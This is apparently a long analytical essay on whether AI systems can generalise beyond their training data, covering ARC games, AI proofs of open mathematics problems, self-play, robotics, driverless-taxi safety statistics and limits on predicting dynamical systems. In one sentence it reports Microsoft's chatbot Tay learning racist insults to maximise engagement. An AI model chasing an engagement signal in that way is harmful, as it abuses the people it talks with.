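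Practice can explain the result only if Astra learned something from it that carries over to games with different rules. Astra's notes suggest that it worked out the rules as it played. It recorded them in a compact algebra of its own, with entries for the length of each moving part and the order in which to extend or shorten the parts. In another set-up, where Astra could run its own code, it wrote a program to navigate the maze in tu93, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols. It checked its predictions against what happened. The individual elements of the game, such as walls and patrols, may still have been familiar from training.

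ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim it is AGI. The games have a narrow format and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and Landgrebe and Smith would say something similar.

### Problems that nobody had solved

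A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but it can be hard to confirm that a problem is unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found existing solutions in papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the online database of Erdős problems, did not know about.

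Bloom later worked with Epoch AI, a research organisation, on a more careful test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) presents 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems as the most interesting and apparently the most difficult. Mathematicians had studied most of them intensively for decades, so an overlooked solution is less likely.

To solve one of the 68 conjectures, a model has to prove it or its negation in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model works without internet access or human help, but it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

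In further, less systematic attempts, Astra solved three more. One was a question Erdős first asked in 1931 about sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best previous construction had brought it down to about 22% of 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

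The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and 63 of the conjectures remained unsolved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such breakthroughs as "real but still fairly uncommon". The test may underestimate the models' ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be much more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

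Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, so contamination could not explain their successes. Future models may train on the published solutions, in which case Epoch AI would have to leave those problems out to compare models fairly.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

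Many of those 17 solutions came from OpenAI, which on 6 October published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of them. That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not release the problems that the model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) adds that several mathematicians suspect that the model proposed some of the questions itself, because they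 were so specific. A system that can choose its questions may choose ones that suit its methods, which the model could not do with Bloom's list.

About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error that also undermined the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof.

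Even when a proof passes Lean's checks, a person must judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. The Lean code may also differ from the text it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

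On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers, which accepted every step. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, so it is not evidence of what Claude can do alone.

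### New results from known methods

A critic could accept all these proofs and still deny that the models went beyond their training data, which may have contained every idea the proofs used. Two of the ten results by Astra that OpenAI published in August 2026 give this objection some support. One is an example of a group (a kind of algebraic structure) that simpler groups cannot approximate in a certain way. Mathematicians had long wondered whether any such group existed. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Astra's key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". The other result, about packing balls in spaces of very many dimensions, depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller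 and a collaborator. Miller complained that OpenAI had not credited them.

Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao described contamination as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the model reproduces a solution from the literature. Towards the other, it recombines known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. They add that a small change to existing methods can solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

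Whether such a proof is out of distribution therefore depends on which aspect of it is compared with the training data. The theorem and the combination of ideas are new, but the ideas themselves are not. This is compositional generalisation, which the experiments with sprites and artificial modules demonstrated on a small scale. Much of human mathematics is made in the same way, so it would be unfair to dismiss a machine's proof as mere recombination.

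Some problems may require more than recombining known methods. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists accepted the result in November after checking that the Lean version matched the problem. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable groundwork for the second half of the problem, the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If an AI system solved the mass gap soon, that would be better evidence than any result so far that such systems can invent a missing method.

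The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might already be evidence of this kind. In March, Tao said that mathematicians prized the problem because they were fairly sure that solving it would take a new type of mathematics or an unknown connection between two existing areas. Nobody yet understands the proof's 17 million lines well enough to know whether they contain either. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people created.

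### How finely to divide the cases

If each problem is a separate kind of case, these results count against the claim that success on a kind of case requires training data that covers it. They also contradict Landgrebe and Smith's claim that systems like ChatGPT are limited to the contents of their training material, if "contents" means particular questions and answers. The results also weaken the argument from the number of possible conversations. Possible proofs are also impossible to list, yet a model that had seen a tiny fraction of them found new ones.

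A defender of the claim can group the problems into broader kinds. If the kinds are "proofs in combinatorics" and "games on a grid", the training data probably covered them all. Success on these problems is also consistent with the view that generalisation requires shared structure, since new theorems follow the same rules of logic as old ones, and the ARC games rely on the same core knowledge as many other games.

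### Exact checking

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check an answer even if nobody knew it beforehand. Suppose a model has a 1 in 200 chance of finding a correct proof in one attempt. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one. Lean can check each attempt and reject the failures. Without a checker, somebody would have to search through hundreds of plausible but wrong arguments. Astra benefited from repeated attempts on the Erdős problems, since it solved two of them in only one of three attempts each.

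The ARC games have a similar advantage, because the player can try an action and see whether the prediction was right. A doctor who prescribes a treatment may never learn whether another would have worked better, and no program can certify that a reply to a grieving friend is tactful. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Success in mathematics, where Lean can check proofs, therefore doesn't answer Landgrebe and Smith's objection that a machine cannot score a conversation as won or lost.

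## Can a system make or gather the data it was not given?

The argument against learned general intelligence assumes that people collect the training set before a system goes into use. Landgrebe and Smith say that even "self-learning" models "behave deterministically once they have been trained and deployed". But some systems produce their own examples, and others collect them when they meet a new situation. Astra, for example, worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by trying actions. If these methods work in open-ended settings, it matters much less that nobody can sample future cases in advance.

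### Self-play

The first AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating moves from human games. Its successor of 2017, AlphaGo Zero, studied no human games and started from the rules, as Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* (2021) recounts. It has a network that looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. At first these outputs are random. Training then repeats four steps:

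1. Before each move, the program explores about 1,600 continuations, using the network to decide which ones deserve attention. Looking ahead usually yields a better move than the network's first guess.
2. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
3. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, and its estimates towards the actual results.
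4. The improved network guides the next search, which therefore produces better games to learn from.

David Silver and colleagues reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that self-play works only in "completely rule-determined confined settings". They also write that DeepMind's engineers supplied "carefully packaged examples" of play, which is true of the first AlphaGo but not of AlphaGo Zero. They don't object to self-play itself, which a footnote in their book calls an appropriate use of synthetic data, so the dispute is about where else it can work.

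Self-play needs a way to generate situations and a way to score the outcome, and the rules of Go provide both. Mathematics has no limit on its problems, but Lean can score a proof. In 2024, after people had translated that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean, DeepMind's AlphaProof made up variations of them, trained on its own proofs of those variations during the contest, and solved three of the six problems. So self-play does not need a confined setting, though it does need something close to a rule-determined one.

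Conversation has no exact score, and using a poor substitute can be worse than using none. In Quanta Magazine (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos says that Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users, learned to produce racist insults because they were the best way to maximise engagement. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day.

Self-play can leave gaps in the training data, even in Go. Tony Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a superhuman program that had learned by self-play, and it won more than 97% of its games. Amateurs could beat this opponent, but it lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect. A strong amateur learned the trick and used it to beat such programs himself. KataGo had played millions of games, but only against opponents that played like KataGo, so positions of this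 kind hardly ever arose.

### Simulators that keep changing

A robot can't practise millions of times without wearing out, so engineers often train it in a simulator. Every simulator gets some things wrong, such as the friction of a fingertip, and a network can come to depend on those errors. Domain randomisation is a way round this. The engineers give the simulator new settings for every attempt, varying friction, weights, lighting and so on, and train the network to do well on average:

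```
minimise the average, over settings s drawn at random, of the loss in simulator s
```

If the real world behaves like one of the possible settings, it is just another variation for the network. The engineers only need to know a range that includes the true friction. They are trying to create data that covers a place where they have collected none.

In 2018, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a block to a requested position. The real hand typically managed 13 turns in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. After training without the variation, it typically managed none. With the variation, the network needed about 100 years of simulated practice instead of three. A year later, the hand could carry out the moves that a conventional program had worked out to solve a Rubik's Cube. It succeeded in 60% of attempts on moderately scrambled cubes and 20% on the hardest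 ones.

The hand also coped with wearing a rubber glove and being prodded with a toy giraffe, neither of which had been simulated. One reason may be that the network had a memory of recent events. When the researchers wiped this memory during an attempt, the hand slowed for a while and then recovered. Training in so many simulators had apparently taught the network to estimate how its current surroundings behaved and adjust to them.

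Domain randomisation needs people who know what to vary. It is easier to list the physical properties of a block than the ways a kitchen can be untidy, so robots for homes have relied more on real data. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 on tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in around 100 homes. The recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training, and the rest came from other robots, laboratories and the web.

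The robot performed better as the number of training homes rose. With about 100 homes, it did roughly as well as a version also trained on data from the test homes. Leaving out the data from other kinds of robot made it clearly worse. A new home is mostly a new arrangement of sinks, plates and drawers, so its performance in the test homes is further evidence that networks can handle new combinations if the training data include the parts. The robot still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles.

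### Learning after deployment

Test-time training adjusts a network's parameters to each new case. Yu Sun and colleagues (2020) did this with a task that needs no labels. The program turns a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to tell by how much. The network learns this alongside its main job of classifying pictures, and both tasks use the same early layers. When a photograph taken in fog arrives, the program first trains those layers on rotated copies of it, then classifies it:

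```
new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the rotation loss on this picture
answer         = output of the network with the new parameters
```

This improved accuracy on pictures with fog, blur or noise. Landgrebe and Smith could point out that the network and the adjustment procedure together still form one deterministic program, but its answers now depend on data from deployment as well as on the original sample. The method cannot teach the network the name of an animal it has never learned, because a foggy photograph contains information about the fog but not the animal's name.

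A system can also experiment to learn how an unfamiliar world works. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA (2023), trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. Each task has hidden rules. For example, touching one object with another might turn both into a third object that the agent needs. AdA gets several trials at the same task and remembers the earlier ones. On tasks held back from training, it improved within a few trials, about as quickly as people did. Its parameters stayed fixed during these trials, so it was learning in context from evidence it had collected itself.

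AdA needed practice at discovering rules in a great many worlds that the same program had generated, though it did not need examples of each test task. Its success is therefore consistent with the condition of shared structure. It is much weaker evidence about worlds where objects don't combine in this way, or where a failed experiment does lasting damage.

### Agents as a remedy

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that adjusting a model can never be enough. Some questions need facts that are in neither the model's parameters nor the input, such as yesterday's news or the contents of a private document. Others need exact calculation, which they think networks do unreliably. They propose an agent that diagnoses how a case differs from the training data, chooses among several responses,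 can use resources outside the model, and checks the result before deciding whether to try again. It might look up the news, use a calculator for a twenty-digit multiplication, adapt to an unfamiliar type of medical image, or pass a case it can't handle to a person.

The paper reports no experiments. Wang and colleagues say in the abstract that they prove there are inputs no adjustment can handle, but the main text gives only an "argument sketch". They also propose that a system with outside resources can handle everything it could handle before, and more if the resources supply something the model lacks. They call this proposition "tautological by design".

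The part of the argument about news also depends on what counts as adjusting the model. A developer who can retrieve yesterday's article could train the model on it instead. Wang and colleagues object that this is slow and expensive and can damage what the model has already learned. These are good practical reasons to use retrieval, but they do not show a limit on what parameters can hold.

The first step, detecting that a case is unfamiliar, is probably the hardest, because an overconfident network will not look anything up. Wang and colleagues leave better diagnosis to future research. They also concede that agents fail in new ways, since searches return wrong documents and errors accumulate over many steps. But a person can inspect a retrieved document more easily than a fact stored in billions of parameters.

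### What continual learning still lacks

Continual learning means that a system keeps acquiring knowledge and skills during use and retains them, rather than looking up the same fact every day. The oldest obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. New training changes the same parameters that store earlier skills, and nothing in the new examples penalises losing those skills. Engineers can mix old examples with the new ones, but they then have to keep a representative sample of everything the system should remember. They can also discourage changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, but this leaves the system less and less freedom to learn.

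Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two categories of ImageNet pictures apart. In one set-up, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. Regularly resetting a few little-used units largely prevented the decline. This is encouraging, but telling two kinds of picture apart is far simpler than the work of an assistant who must remember a client's preferences for years.

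A system that learns from everyone who uses it also needs a way to tell which users are reliable, as Tay's users showed. Developers still mostly retrain large language models in separate rounds and rely on notes and retrieved text between rounds.

### Driverless taxis

City traffic is a severe test, because no dataset contains every combination of road, weather and human behaviour. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs more than 4,000 driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

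The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas. They read the description of every reported crash and counted those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The table gives crashes per million miles from their study and from Waymo's own analysis:

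| Source and miles driven | Crashes counted | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | Serious enough for the police | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | With an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Waymo, 271 million | With an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Waymo, 271 million | With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the human rate. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, which covered 56 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

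Some of the advantage has little to do with driving, because about half the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though that figure is based on two crashes. There is too little data to say much about deaths yet. Human drivers in these areas had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or 1.1 per 50 million miles. Waymo had none over that distance, but drivers no safer than average would have a one-in-three chance of the same result.

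### Where the taxis fail

All these comparisons exclude freeways, where Waymo has had serious trouble. Its cars entered active construction zones several times, and in November 2026 California barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It had already issued a recall that year because its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

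Another recall followed a crash in May. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that an officer directing traffic had waved the car to a stop. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car rolled forward into a collision because the junction looked ordinary and empty. The right response depended on a gesture made several seconds earlier, much as Jack's reply to Mary depended on an earlier round of their conversation.

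Collecting examples of failures has not always fixed them. In late 2025, Waymo updated its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations known to the federal safety regulator occurred after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

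The cars can also ask remote workers for advice, and the workers make mistakes too. According to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, one car stopped behind a school bus in January and then drove on because a remote worker had wrongly confirmed that no children were present. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars stalled at dead traffic lights, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them. The cars therefore achieved their low crash rates with help from remote staff and under the company's restrictions on where they drive.

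### Proof or a better record

Rapaport quotes a passage about self-driving cars in which Landgrebe and Smith demand "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof" and say that no one can attain it for complex systems. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't have that reliability either. He would accept new kinds of accident as long as the total number of serious ones fell. Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of American road-safety officials, makes a similar point in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He says that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record.

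On surface streets in the cities studied, Waymo appears to meet Rapaport's standard for injuries. It does not meet Landgrebe and Smith's standard, which requires proof, and no learned system could. But under their own definition of general intelligence, a machine need only cope with the problems of the human world with "a degree of adequacy at least similar to that of human beings". That is a much weaker requirement, so the lack of proof does not show that a machine fails to meet it.

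The average human driver is a low standard, however, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also reports the objection that many human-driven cars are old, so part of the difference may come from automatic braking and better sensors. A crash rate also mostly reflects common situations, while the critics are concerned with rare ones. Thousands of cars run the same software and may all make the same mistake at a closed lane, whereas one human driver's confusion does not spread to other drivers.

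### Obtaining the data later

Most of these methods still need representative data but get it in other ways. AlphaGo Zero generated its games from the rules of Go, the robot hand practised in a simulation built on engineers' knowledge of physics, and an agent that looks up the news gets the missing fact from someone who wrote it down. Waymo also changes the deployment distribution to suit the system. It took its cars off freeways when they could not handle closed lanes there. This is sensible engineering, but it does not work for a system that must cope with whatever happens.

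Even so, the methods weaken the claim that nobody can sample the conversations or streets of the future. A system that can gather evidence when it meets a new situation does not need that sample in advance, but it does need informative feedback and the ability to make mistakes without serious harm. A robot hand can drop a block thousands of times, but a driverless taxi cannot safely learn to avoid children by trial and error. Conversation is somewhere in between, because people often say when they have been misunderstood, but a friend who takes offence may stop replying.

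## How far can open-ended systems be predicted?

A system that gathers its own evidence still has to predict what will happen next, and critics often say that economies, ecosystems and conversations are too complex for that. "Too complex" can mean at least four things, each of which rules out something different. Small errors may grow quickly (chaos). An average over many cases may be a poor guide to any single one (non-ergodicity). Things may appear that no earlier record contains. Finally, there may be no general method for answering the question, however much data one has.

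### Chaos

Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop whatever stands before the decimal point, and repeat. If two starting numbers differ by one millionth, the difference is two millionths after one step and four millionths after two. After 20 steps it has grown about a millionfold, and the two sequences no longer resemble each other. Better measurement helps surprisingly little:

```
error at the start     steps until the error reaches full size
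one millionth          about 20
one billionth          about 30
one trillionth         about 40
```

But the sequence's long-run distribution is still easy to predict. From almost any starting number, half of the values fall below 0.5 and a tenth fall between 0.2 and 0.3. We can therefore give the odds for step 50, even though a measurement accurate to one millionth is too imprecise to predict the value itself. Chaos rules out long-range prediction of an individual path, but the distribution can stay fixed, and a long record can sample it well.

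Even a perfect copy of a chaotic system would soon drift away from the original because of tiny rounding errors. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) therefore judge a learned model by comparing how much time it and the real system spend in each region of state space, instead of comparing them moment by moment.

Chaos can make a system's equations easier to learn. A frictionless pendulum, which is not chaotic, keeps the same energy throughout its swing. If that energy is 2 units in a recording, any term multiplied by (energy − 2) is zero for the whole recording and could be added to the pendulum's equation. The altered equation would still fit the data perfectly, but it would make wrong predictions as soon as a harder push raised the pendulum's energy.

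A chaotic system visits many more states, which leaves less room for such alterations. Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, proved that a single endless trajectory is enough to identify the Lorenz system, a simple three-equation model of atmospheric convection. The trajectory traces a shape with a fractal dimension of about 2.06. Within a broad class of smooth equations, any two that agree on a shape of more than two dimensions must agree everywhere in three-dimensional space. In experiments with a related system, learned models could predict unfamiliar conditions only once the system had become chaotic.

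Real recordings are short and noisy, so the proof guarantees less in practice than it seems to. *Deficiency of equation-finding approach to data-driven modeling of dynamical systems* (2025) points out that models with different structures can produce almost indistinguishable chaotic behaviour. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) reports that equations containing none of the true terms can predict held-out data perfectly. Accurate predictions on data similar to the training data are therefore weak evidence that a model's equation is correct.

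### When the average player gets rich and most players lose

Suppose a player bets everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the player's money, and tails takes away 40%. Four players who start with $100 and get the four possible results of two tosses end up like this:

| Tosses | Money after two rounds |
|---|---|
| Heads, heads | $225 |
| Heads, tails | $90 |
| Tails, heads | $90 |
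| Tails, tails | $36 |
| Average | $110.25 |

The average has grown by 5% a round, yet three of the four players have lost money. A typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one head and one tail together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the typical player would have 52 cents, but the average over a huge number of players would be about $13,150, because a few very lucky players would hold nearly all the money.

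A process is ergodic if the average over time for one case equals the average over many cases at one time. The money in this game is not ergodic. A forecaster who recorded one round from each of a million players would correctly find an average gain of 5%, but would badly mislead a player about what to expect from a lifetime of such bets.

Even so, the game is easy to model exactly. A player with k heads in n rounds has 100 × 1.5^k × 0.6^(n−k) dollars, and the binomial formula gives the probability of each k. A player therefore has about a 14% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds. Averaging the logarithms of the factors 1.5 and 0.6, instead of the percentage changes, gives the right growth rate for a typical player. Non-ergodicity does not prevent prediction, though it does make it wrong to substitute one kind of average for another.

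A single history is more of a problem when it never visits some of the possibilities. A ball that rolls with friction in a landscape with two valleys comes to rest in one of them. Someone who has only watched it settle in the left-hand valley has no record of it settling in the right-hand one, however long the recording. Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to the same resting place its basin of attraction. Göring and colleagues point out that each basin has its own long-run statistics, so data from one basin do not cover another.

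### New species, words and institutions

The state of a system is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment, and its state space is the set of all possible lists. For an island with rabbits and foxes, the two population sizes might be enough. If a ship brings rats, the list needs a third number for the rat population. That number would have been zero in every earlier record, so the records contain no direct evidence of how fast rats multiply there or how they affect the rabbits.

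New institutions have a similar effect. Suppose a government starts to insure bank deposits. A model of bank runs based on data from earlier decades has no variable for the insurance, and customers now have less reason to withdraw their savings when they hear a rumour.

Such changes undermine the assumption of a fixed distribution much more than chaos does. If a chaotic system's rules stay the same, a longer record can give a better sample of the same distribution. In the coin game, the odds in the next round never change. But the island's old distribution gives every state with rats a probability of zero. Reweighting the old records cannot correct for that, as with the missing children at the clinic, and adding another century of records from before the ship arrived cannot correct for it either.

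Whether a variable is new depends partly on how one describes the system. A language model reads text as tokens, so a newly coined word is usually a new sequence of familiar tokens. An ecologist could describe animals by body size, diet and rate of reproduction instead of by species, and use data on other rodents to predict what the rats will do. Both descriptions represent something new as a new combination of familiar parts, which networks can sometimes handle.

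This works only if the description includes what matters. The spelling of a new word may reveal little about its meaning, though the sentences around it may reveal more. The rats might eat the eggs of a ground-nesting bird, and the old data on diet might have no entry for eggs. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that the distribution of conversations is "constantly changing" is strongest if it means that people keep adding to what a description of conversation would have to include. That is much harder to cope with than changes in how the same features are combined.

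### Questions without a general method

Some questions about a system have no general method of solution, even for someone who knows its rules exactly. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Some dynamical systems can imitate any computer, so no general method can determine whether they will ever reach a particular state, although it is still possible to calculate their next thousand steps.

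Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024), in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, proved a related result for a learner that does not know the rules and has only data. Suppose a system moves from state x to state F(x) at each step. One way to analyse it is to look for a measurement g and a number λ such that:

```
g(F(x)) = λ · g(x)   for every state x
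```

Each step then multiplies the measurement by λ. If λ is 0.9, the measurement shrinks by 10% a step, and if λ is a complex number, it can describe an oscillation. These values of λ, along with those for which the equation can hold to any desired accuracy, form part of the Koopman spectrum, which summarises a system's rhythms and trends.

Colbrook and colleagues gave the learner ideal conditions. It can measure F at as many points as it likes, to any precision, and it produces a series of estimates as the data accumulate. The estimates must approach the right spectrum for every system in a given class. No deterministic algorithm can achieve this for either of two classes:

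- continuous, reversible systems on a disc that preserve area, as an idealised frictionless system does;
- smooth, reversible systems on a line segment, with limits on how steeply F can change.

Randomised algorithms cannot guarantee a better than 50% chance of success on these classes either. For each algorithm, the proof constructs a system on which it fails. At any stage, the algorithm has measured only finitely many points, so the system can be altered between them in a way that leaves every measurement unchanged but changes the spectrum drastically. Once the algorithm has reached the new answer using further data, another alteration on a smaller scale makes that answer wrong too. The limit of these alterations is a single system on which the algorithm's estimates never converge.

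Such a system is very special because it is tailored to one algorithm at ever smaller scales. But Colbrook and colleagues write that the failures are "not rare pathological cases". They point out that the classes include widely studied systems and that the underlying difficulties are common. Long-run averages can converge arbitrarily slowly, and passing behaviour can be hard to distinguish from lasting behaviour. The theorem is a good reason to distrust any method said to work for every system, but it does not show how many systems in these classes cause trouble.

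The result also concerns the spectrum, which depends on a system's behaviour over unlimited time. Short-range prediction can be easy for systems in the same class. Suppose F is defined on a line segment of length 1, its slope is never steeper than 2, and a learner has measured it at intervals of 0.001. Every point is then within 0.0005 of a measured point, so the value of F at the nearest measured point predicts the next state to within 0.001.

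The University of Cambridge, in its account of the work, describes some of these problems as essentially unsolvable. That is looser than the theorem, which rules out only methods that reach the answer in a single limit. Colbrook and colleagues show that the spectrum can be learned for all continuous systems in their setting if the learner takes several limits in succession:

| What the learner can assume | Successive limits needed |
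|---|---|
| The system preserves volume, and F has a known degree of smoothness | 1 |
| Only one of these | 2 |
| Only that F is continuous | 3 |

With two limits, the learner might choose ten quantities to measure, collect data until the averages for those ten settle, and then start again with twenty. However, no universal rule can determine how much data is enough before the learner moves on. This is a serious limitation in practice because real data are always finite. These results may help explain why chatbots drift in long answers, but that is so far only a conjecture.

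When both assumptions hold, the method needs one limit and provides error bounds. Colbrook and colleagues also used it on monthly satellite data of Arctic sea ice. For 2012 to 2020, it was more accurate than IceNet, a deep-learning model, and SEAS5, a physics-based one, at predicting which areas would be open water more than one month ahead. Training took less than a second on a laptop.

### Predicting the valley nobody has seen

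The landscape with two valleys is a simple way to test prediction beyond the observed behaviour. Göring and colleagues trained three common kinds of model on data from one basin of the Duffing system, which moves much like the rolling ball. The models reproduced that basin well but failed in the other, and more data from the first basin did not help. The researchers also proved that if a class of models is flexible enough, it contains infinitely many models that fit one basin perfectly and get another wrong.

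The same networks could represent both basins, since they learned both when the training data included them. But when a network that had learned both received further ordinary training on only one, it moved away from a solution that already worked, and its error on the other basin rose about twentyfold.

A method called SINDy did better because it had more knowledge built in. It builds an equation from a list of candidate terms, such as x, x² and x³. With the right terms on the list, data from one basin were enough to predict the other. When the list lacked the x³ term, which is part of the Duffing system, the equation was accurate only near the training data, if at all.

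Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, then found that a network can succeed without such a list. They used reservoir computers, which keep a random network fixed and train only its output layer. Their Duffing system had resting points near −3.16 and +3.16, and all ten training trajectories ended at −3.16. Given the first ten observations from a new starting point, the trained network could predict which resting point the system would reach, even when it was the one absent from the training data.

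This is further evidence against the claim that success requires training data covering every kind of outcome. It is consistent with Göring and colleagues' theorem, because many wrong models can exist without training always producing one. But the evidence comes from simulations of two simple systems that always come to rest, the Duffing system and a magnetic pendulum.

### Across a tipping point

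A system's behaviour can also change because its conditions change. In the Lorenz system, one number represents the strength of the heating. Below about 24.74, the system can settle into either of two steady states. Above that value, both states are unstable and the motion is chaotic. This value is a tipping point, and training data taken only from the steady states contains no examples of the chaotic motion beyond it.

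Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, trained models on many versions of a system, each under different conditions. The model learned one set of parameters shared by all versions, plus one or two numbers for each version that describe how it differs from the others. Earlier researchers had noticed that these numbers often track the real condition, such as how strongly the system is heated. To predict an unfamiliar regime, Trede and colleagues extended the trend in these numbers beyond the training range.

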